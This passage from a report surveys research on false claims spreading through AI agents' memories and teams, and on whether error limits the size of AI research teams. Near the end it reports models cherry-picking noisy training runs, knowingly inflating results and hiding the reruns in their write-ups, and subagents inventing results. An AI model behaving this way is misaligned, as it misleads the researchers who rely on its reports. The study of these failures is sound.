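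| Who judged the runs | Deletion rule | Hospital | Driving | Network |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer key | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Answer key | Rarely used | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Answer key | Bad outcomes | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Answer key | Both | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |
| Language model | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model | Rarely used | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
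| Language model | Bad outcomes | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Language model | Both | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |

Deleting rarely used examples shrank the memories by 60–85% and changed success rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. But this pruning won't remove false claims that agents look up often, and those are the most likely to spread.

Deleting examples after bad outcomes helped all three agents when outcomes were judged against an answer key. When the language model was the judge, deletion made the network agent 7.6 points less accurate, leaving it worse than it had been with only its original examples. Deletion therefore has the same weakness as verification, because a poor judge removes good entries and keeps bad ones.

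Some of the gains come from removing examples that are poor guides to new tasks, even if they are correct. Many of the deleted hospital examples looked similar to new tasks but led to quite different outputs.

### Correcting memories instead of deleting them

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could repair their own memories. They gave nine models a mix of sound and misleading memories, such as a story about coffee curing a headache, with no mention of the risks. Each case had three rounds, and the agent's answers went into its memory after each round. In 108 cases users asked for advice, and in 83 the agent used tools to carry out a task.

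By the third round, the models gave unsafe advice in 75% of cases on average. This fell to 55% when they were instructed to evaluate memories critically, and to 35% when they had a tool for rewriting misleading memories. In the tool-use cases, the unsafe share was 84% with no defence, 83% with the instructions and 76% with the rewriting tool.

Agents with the rewriting tool could also search the web in the advice cases, but not in the tool-use cases. Outside evidence may therefore explain part of the larger improvement in the advice cases, although the two kinds of case also differed in other ways.

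New errors also worked against the corrections. When simulated users praised risky advice and criticised cautious answers, the unsafe share with the rewriting tool rose from 39% in the first round to 50% in the third.

### Keeping unconfirmed entries out of decisions

A softer approach is to store a claim but stop agents from relying on it until it passes a check. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a shared memory that works this way. A new entry starts as tentative, and other agents normally can't see it. The software then checks how reliable the source is, whether the entry is still valid, whether it conflicts with other entries and whether anyone has withdrawn something it depends on. Agents can't take irreversible actions, such as paying a refund, while a tentative entry awaits a decision.

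If someone later withdraws an entry, the software also withdraws the beliefs derived from it and sets aside any summaries that used it. Withdrawing an entry can therefore correct an error and its recorded consequences together.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 cases, 60 of which contained a trap such as an outdated entry arriving after a correction. Depending on the model, agents using MemTX succeeded in 76–96% of cases, compared with 68–83% for the best of eight alternatives. MemTX came first on four of the five models and was slightly behind on GPT-5.5. When agents could read tentative entries, success fell to 69%. The team wrote the cases to trigger the failures that MemTX addresses, so its lead may be smaller in ordinary work.

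A harder set of cases exposed two gaps. When an agent copied private information into a shared summary without recording the source, every system failed every time, because the software had no link from the summary back to the source. Agents could also resubmit an outdated entry after the software rejected it. The software no longer treated the second attempt as late, and on three of the five models no system stopped it.

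### Rolling back only what depended on the error

Restoring an agent's entire memory to an earlier state is simple, but it discards everything the agent has learned since. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed a more selective rollback in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. Their software records which memories each claim, action and later memory relied on. Once someone identifies a faulty memory, the software deletes it and uses these records to find what depended on it. It keeps any of these items that also had a trusted source unaffected by the error, then reruns the steps needed for a new answer.

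The team compared this with other repairs in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases, using GPT-4o. They checked whether the repaired agent gave the right answer, then repeated the question in a fresh session to see whether the error returned. The fourth column is the share of cases repaired multiplied by the share of repaired cases that stayed correct.

| Repair | Right answer after repair | Error returned in repaired cases | Right both times | Correct memories kept | Model calls |
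|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete all memories | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Selective rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Selective rollback, rerunning every step it can | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Selective rollback repaired the most answers at first, but repairs planned by a language model lasted better. Rerunning every possible step gave the best lasting result, at about four times the cost. The main problem for selective rollback was outdated memories, where the error returned in 78.1% of repaired cases.

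Wang and colleagues identified the faulty memories for every method, so the results don't measure how hard they are to find. The cases also barely tested the removal of copies. Of 143 memories that might have inherited an error, 141 had independent support, and the software set none of the 143 aside.

When nobody knows which entries are false, records of their sources can help. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven clean-up methods on a memory with 30 planted entries. It scored each method by taking the harmonic mean of the share of bad entries removed and the share of usefulness kept, then multiplying it by a measure of how well the method stopped the errors from returning. Doing nothing and deleting everything therefore both score zero.

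Deleting all entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best result. Software that scanned the entries' content scored 0.036, because it looked for malicious instructions and leaked secrets, not plausible false facts. But deletion by source wouldn't have removed the 14 March date, which came from a trusted teammate.

Xiong and colleagues, *MemEvoBench*, and Wang and colleagues all studied single agents, and Li and colleagues used small scripted cases. It is unclear from these comparisons how much any pruning rule would reduce error coverage across hundreds of agents.

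### Warnings and corrections on the simulated web

In their experiment on made-up claims, Yu and colleagues tested four ways to protect or correct a group of five honest agents running on Qwen3-8B. They silenced the fabricator at round 5 in every condition. Two of the measures applied from the start, and the other two began after round 5, when most agents had already accepted the claim.

| Measure | Honest agents accepting the claim | Claims that all five accepted |
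|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" labels on the original web pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One refutation article for each claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction broadcast to every agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The reminder was a single sentence instructing agents to form their own judgement and assess information before relying on it, without specifying which claim to doubt. An agent that followed it would still find several articles supporting the claim and none against it. The official labels had a similar weakness because the labelled pages never mentioned the made-up thing, so they gave agents no reason to reject it.

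The corrections worked better because they addressed the claim itself. The broadcast reached every agent directly. A refutation article gave agents specific reasons to doubt the claim, but they had to find the article through a search that returned only three results, and by then the fabricator had published five articles and the honest agents up to 25.

The broadcast was also more forceful. It was presented as a platform's fact-check and said the claim was false, whereas the article was meant to argue only that the evidence was insufficient. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reach from the effect of wording.

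Even after the broadcast, 27.8% of agents accepted the claim, compared with 4.1% when the model had no discussion or search. The broadcast mostly broke up unanimous groups. For claims that at least one agent didn't accept, about 19% of agents still accepted the claim after the broadcast.

This kind of correction requires knowing that a claim is false. Yu and colleagues knew because they had invented the claims. A platform that was unsure could issue a general warning but would have to investigate before sending a correction. They didn't test what happens when the platform is wrong. Agents that readily follow an official notice might abandon a true belief just as quickly.

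### What is known about timing

Correcting an error should be easier before agents have built much work on it, but there is little direct evidence for this. In Xie and colleagues' tests of agent frameworks, the error had affected 1.0 rounds of work ("polluted rounds") when the researchers intervened at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

The count measures how much work a late correction leaves to redo, not whether the correction succeeds. It would rise with later corrections even if every agent accepted them immediately, because the team would have been working longer. Xie and colleagues also intervened with the architect agent at steps 2 and 6 but with the quality-assurance agent at step 4, so the three figures differ in the agent used as well as in timing.

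A better test would be to send the same correction to the same agents at different times, then measure error coverage a fixed number of rounds after each correction. The experiment on the simulated web doesn't allow this comparison either, because both corrections began at the same point.

### Cleaning every store

Removing a false claim from one agent's memory helps little if the claim remains in messages, files or other agents' memories. On the simulated web, agents that could search accepted the false claim about as often without a private memory as with one, so deleting their memories would probably have had little effect while the articles remained online.

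Suppose each remaining copy of a claim has a 5% chance per round of convincing an agent again, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance that the agent readopts the claim within ten rounds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Removing two of the copies lowers that chance to about 40%.

Some traces don't contain the original claim. *MemCut* (2026), which concerns private information, treats a fact as recoverable when an agent can piece it together from other entries. In its test cases, preventing this could require deleting up to five more messages. The budget agent's final check on 10 March is a similar trace, because it depends on the wrong deadline without stating it.

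A full clean-up on the grant team would need roughly these steps:

1. Confirm the correct date from the funder's call, not from the team's own files.
2. Pause work that depends on the deadline, and hide the affected entries from searches without deleting them yet.
3. Trace the date through messages, private notes, summaries and files, including plans that depend on it without stating it.
4. Correct the shared files first, then the private memories, so that agents don't pick up the error again from the folder. Rebuild the schedules that relied on it, and keep work that has independent support.
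5. Send every agent the correct date and the evidence for it, and keep that correction in memory.
6. Repair any effects outside the team, for example by writing to applicants who received the wrong deadline.
7. Restart the work, then check later whether the wrong date has returned.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating faulty entries and recording their history before deleting them, because early deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find copies. Another survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), adds that the search for copies should cover actions as well as claims. These recommendations rest more on reasoning than on tests with teams of agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that research on rollback dealt almost entirely with single agents.

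Some evidence supports leaving a note where something has been removed. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) deleted parts of coding agents' working context during a task. When it removed half of the tool output and left only fragments, 67 of one agent's runs went into loops, and the agent sometimes tried to repair what it took for damaged files. When it replaced whole outputs with a deletion notice, eight runs looped. Long-term memory may behave differently, but an agent that finds an unexplained gap there could also try to fill it.

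The hidden copies are also useful if the correction turns out to be wrong. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making both retention and deletion reversible where possible. If the funder really had moved the deadline to 14 March, the team could restore the old schedule instead of rebuilding it.

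## Error as a limit on the size of AI research teams

Checking claims and fixing the problems false ones cause takes effort that agents could have spent on new work. If that effort grows faster than the team, extra agents add little beyond a certain team size. Whether such a limit exists matters for forecasts of AI progress, many of which assume that companies will soon run huge numbers of AI researchers. In an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would advance if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it.

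Three simple calculations suggest how error could hold back an AI research team. Their numbers are illustrative, not measured, and their assumptions often fail.

### A thousand votes that count as three

Suppose 1,000 agents vote on whether a new training method works. If each is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, the majority is almost certain to be right. But copies of one model are prone to common-cause errors. By the formula already used for panels of verifiers, n agents whose errors have an average correlation of r count as

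n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from comparing how much an average vote fluctuates. If each vote has variance v, the average of n correlated votes has variance v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, while the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

When r is 0.3, 1,000 agents count as about 3.3 independent votes. The first ten count as 2.7, so the other 990 add only about 0.6. In Kohli's panel of nine models, the first five counted as 1.96 independent votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22.

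This calculation applies to pooled judgement, in which every agent answers the same question, but not to divided work. A thousand agents that each test a different method can do about a thousand times as much testing as one agent, even if they would all have made the same mistake on any one test. Research teams mostly divide their work, so correlated errors matter most when a team decides which results to believe and what to try next.

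Even for pooled judgement, a group with an effective size of 3.3 can be more accurate than three or four independent voters. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a group whose members all copy one shared answer with probability r and otherwise decide independently. Suppose r is 0.3 and the group has 1,000 agents, each right 70% of the time. When they copy, they are right 70% of the time, and when they decide independently, the majority is almost always right. Overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1, or 91%, compared with 78% for a majority vote of three independent agents.

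The remaining 9% is a floor that adding voters cannot lower. According to *Odds Law* (2026), such a floor exists when most of the agents lean towards the wrong answer on some questions, because the group will get those questions wrong however large it is. A large enough majority will still find the truth if whatever the agents share only makes them less reliable and each remains more likely than not to be right. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derived a similar floor and fitted a version of their model to 174,384 votes by 28 language models. Replacing simple majority rule with a better approval threshold reduced the expected loss from errors by about 16% without adding voters.

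The formula also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) points out that wrong answers to open-ended questions tend to differ from one another. If 20% of agents calculate the right number and the rest produce dozens of different wrong ones, the right number can still get the most votes.

The value of r is not fixed either, because agents that read one another's answers become more alike. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly running on small models. On hard arithmetic word problems, 30 agents gave effectively 1.8 different answers when they debated, compared with about 6 when they revised their work without seeing their peers' answers.

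Low variety can be harmless, since 30 agents that all find the right answer produce only one distinct answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured how often agents were right or wrong together. By that measure, the effective size of the team reached a limit whether or not the agents debated. Mixing models from different families was the only change they tried that let a team exceed that limit.

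### Fifty results underneath a new one

Researchers also build on earlier results. Suppose each result has a 2% chance of containing an error that nobody has noticed, and a new result rests on 50 others. If the errors are independent and any one of them would ruin the new result, the chance that its foundations are sound is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If checks catch nine errors in ten, the undetected rate falls to 0.2% and the chance that all 50 earlier results are sound rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. But if the new result depends on 500 others, the same checks leave only a 37% chance that all of them are sound. To get back to 90%, the team would have to catch 99 errors in 100.

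The number of agents doesn't appear in this calculation. A thousand agents working on separate problems face no more risk of error per result than one agent does. A larger team increases that risk only if its members build longer chains of dependent work, or build them so quickly that errors accumulate before anyone finds them.

The calculation also overstates the risk of many kinds of reuse. The conclusion may not depend on some of the 50 results, and others may have independent support. When many agents use a result, they also test it many times by accident. For example, other agents' programs may crash when they call a faulty function. Reuse is much more dangerous when the work built on an error can't expose it, as with the OpenAI agents' false belief about how a grader would judge them.

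The errors may not be independent either. If most come from one flawed dataset, they will be concentrated in the projects that used it, and more of the other projects will be sound than the formula predicts.

### More results than anyone can check

Checking can also set the pace. Suppose a share s of a project has to proceed at a fixed speed however many agents work on it, and the rest divides perfectly among n agents. The project then goes faster by a factor of

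1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use for programs that run on many processors. If checking by people took 10% of the original time, the project could never be more than 10 times faster, however many agents worked on it. It would be 9.2 times faster with 100 agents and 9.9 times faster with 1,000.

This ceiling holds only if nobody can divide or speed up the checking and the team wants to finish a fixed project sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Gustafson's law as a counterpoint, because a bigger team can take on a bigger problem instead. If checking takes a tenth of the schedule however much work the agents do, 100 agents can do about 90 times as much as one agent in the same period. A search for a proof roughly fits this case, because the agents may try thousands of approaches, but only a proof that seems to succeed needs a thorough check.

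The limit on team size returns if every extra result needs its own check. Suppose each agent produces one result a day and the reviewers can examine 20 a day. A twenty-first agent makes the queue longer, unless the team has a quick way to pick out the results most worth reviewing. Reviewers could instead spend less time on each result. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) estimates that if researchers write k times as many manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, the checking per manuscript falls to roughly 1/k of what it was. More errors would presumably get through, and later work would build on less reliable results.

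Choosing what to review may also be getting harder. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, considers whether a paper's visible features are becoming a poorer guide to its quality now that AI can produce them easily.

Checking already seems to constrain some research. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents produced candidate results faster than the researchers running the agents could assess them. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they hadn't checked enough to estimate how much of the whole was correct. The paper also cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The rest spent a quarter or less, so most of these scientists kept at least three quarters of the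 time they saved.

### Error amplification by team structure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most widely applicable measurements of how a team's structure affects its errors. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research, programming and planning in Minecraft.

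The last column of the table divides each structure's average failure rate by that of a single agent.

| Structure | How the agents work | Reported error amplification | Success rate | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | Alone | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | Separately, with their outputs joined at the end | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | In debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
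| Hybrid | Under a coordinator, with some direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | Under a coordinator that checks their work | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification of 17.2 for independent teams from the tokens in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The figure is hard to interpret for these teams because their members had no contact that could fail. It doesn't mean that they made 17 times as many mistakes. Compared with a single agent, they failed only about 18% more often, and teams with the other three structures failed about as often.

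Kim and colleagues give a range of 1.1–1.3 for the increase in failures. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification didn't significantly predict success.

In a separate count of factual errors, teams whose members checked one another or were checked by a coordinator made 22.7% fewer errors than a single agent on average. Independent teams made 4.6% more. This suggests that some checking can reduce a team's errors, but it doesn't show that the reduction continues as the team grows.

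The independent teams also had an unusual handicap because the program that joined their outputs didn't compare them or take a vote. Every structure had the same total budget of reasoning tokens, so each team member had fewer than a single agent did. A company that added AI researchers would normally add computing power as well.

Results varied by task far more than the average suggests. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent, since one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39–70%. Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents, but only up to nine. Teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. These tests show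 that adding agents can stop helping quite soon on a fixed budget, but they are weak evidence about teams of thousands.

### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

Anthropic ran a larger team on work that divides easily. It gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid.

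With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. A comparison group of agents, each assigned its own section of code and unable to coordinate, found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many per token, but the comparison agents had been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the team's finds were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token.

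The team of 45 agents kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so it hadn't run out of them to find. Some agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, which suggests that a second, separately organised search can find many that the first missed, although the overlap was small partly because the agents looked in different places.

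Errors had little chance to accumulate here. An agent that missed a flaw did not undermine anyone else's work, and a false report had to pass peer review and the arbiter before it was counted. Anthropic doesn't say how many reports the reviewers and arbiter rejected or how often they were wrong, so it's unclear how much the checking contributed. The experiment also didn't vary the number of agents.

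### Eighty agents writing one game

Anthropic did vary the number of agents in another experiment. Teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game, and they had to build on one another's code. When an agent finished a change, it opened a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared version of the program. If two changes to the same file conflict, someone has to reconcile them.

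Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents merged a steeply falling share of their pull requests as they grew from 10 agents to 80. At 80 agents, the Sonnet team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus team opened 980, but they completed few of them. Many conflicted with one another and the agents abandoned them, so most of the extra agents' work was wasted.

Three newer models, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, largely avoided this fall and merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so because each agent kept almost entirely to its own files, whereas Sonnet 5's agents regularly worked on files that others had written. This is good evidence that a limit on team size in one generation of models may not hold for the next. Assigning the agents roles, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference.

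But a merged change isn't necessarily correct or useful. Every team produced a bad game, with a baffling interface and a steep learning curve. The newer models had learned to avoid interfering with one another's work, but they still couldn't judge whether the game was good.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Judgement was also the main problem when agents tried to do open-ended AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was meant for. Each lead agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments, and could delegate work to subagents. Researchers who had written the original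 papers then graded the results.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments with little human help. But they tested their best ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and dropped those ideas when the first results were poor. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal could exist.

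Very little of this involved errors spreading unnoticed. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the lead agent, which was told to double-check, caught all five. AI reviewers also spotted many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again.

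A verifier therefore doesn't help much if agents can't act on what it finds. More resources might not have helped either, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. It is less clear whether the AI reviewer could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent spent its whole budget in about two days.

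### Improvements that were only noise

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with a more exact standard of success. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with those of a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method made no real improvement. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain its result.

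Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and used the better scores. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the models' research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

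A larger team could make this problem worse. Suppose many agents test methods that do nothing, and the scores vary randomly around the same average. The best of 10 scores will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A team that simply reports its best score will therefore seem to make bigger discoveries as it grows. In this case, the team can fix the problem with fairly little extra work by running the winning method again and counting only the new scores.

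### Why the field matters

In some fields, checking takes little enough effort to weaken all three calculations. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes that an AI doing research list every assumption missing from a person's request. The person approves or rejects each one, and the AI then writes the argument in Lean, a language for proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

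If the kernel accepts a proof, the steps follow from the assumptions, whether one agent or a thousand worked on it and whether it rests on 50 earlier proofs or 5,000. The team doesn't need to vote, and the check takes little human time. An assumption can still be wrong, or the statement may not mean what the researchers intended. The proposal leaves people to check both because scientific fields have many unwritten rules, such as those about units or acceptable ways of handling data, and a checker can't detect violations of a rule it lacks.

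| Field | A typical check | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | A computer verifies a formal proof | Writing the proof in formal language | A statement that doesn't match the intended question |
| Software | Automatic tests | Writing good tests | Cases that no test covers, or a program that nobody wants |
| Machine learning | New training runs on fresh data | Computing time | Poorly chosen data, or an unimportant question |
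| Biology and medicine | New laboratory work or a clinical trial | Materials and weeks to years of waiting | Effects that appear only in other patients or conditions |

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that fields will speed up at different rates depending on how far they can remove such bottlenecks. It contrasts theoretical computer science, where AI has already found better algorithms, with biomedicine, where researchers are still trying to automate slow steps. Robotic laboratories can already run some experiments in a closed loop, so the differences between fields aren't permanent.

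AI reviewers could reduce the work of checking results where no formal test exists. In one case study in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a model that followed a strict procedure for criticising its own work found a subtle flaw in an advanced cryptography proof. A single success doesn't establish how many flaws such a reviewer would miss. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that automated reviews can be coherent and still overlook decisive flaws in a study's method, or give scores that are too high.

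Separate teams can also repeat one another's work. Suppose two teams produce each of the 50 results in the reuse calculation, and nobody relies on a result unless the teams agree on it. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong at most 0.04% of the time, and the chance that all 50 results are sound rises from 36% to 98%. If the second team repeats a quarter of the first team's mistakes, that chance rises only to a little under 80%. Replication therefore lets extra agents reduce error, but it doubles the work, and its benefit depends on how different the two teams are.

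### A lasting brake or a temporary one

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models will become central to AI development but argues that lasting friction will make progress look closer to linear than exponential. He means friction in general, so error would be only part of it. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science* addresses error more specifically. It treats invented answers and missed rules as permanent properties of language models, which training will not remove and researchers have to manage.

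The results from Kirgis and colleagues and from Epoch show only that the tested agents couldn't be trusted with an open-ended project in 2026 and that people had to check their work. Two snapshots can't show whether this will last. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that most of the people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have those systems write the tests and check the code as well. If AI does the checking, its capacity can grow with the team, so checking no longer has the fixed pace assumed in Amdahl's law. The evaluator METR also reports rapid improvement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,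 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Checking could get harder too, since a result that is hard to evaluate in a test may be just as hard to evaluate in a working team.

The evidence that error limits team size only temporarily is strongest for tasks where success is easy to define, such as writing code that passes its tests or merges without conflict. It is weaker for choosing good research questions and knowing when to abandon a bad idea. Better models also won't necessarily eliminate the errors that remain after majority voting. The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 92% of the time on average, but they tended to make errors on the same items.

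Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind this debate are weaker than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve them. The existing experiments don't show how errors change as a team grows beyond nine agents. Kim and colleagues counted errors but tested at most nine agents, Anthropic tested up to 80 but counted merged code instead, and neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Epoch varied the size of the team. A direct test would give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same research questions and the same computing power per agent. Outside experts would then count each team's sound results and the errors it had missed.
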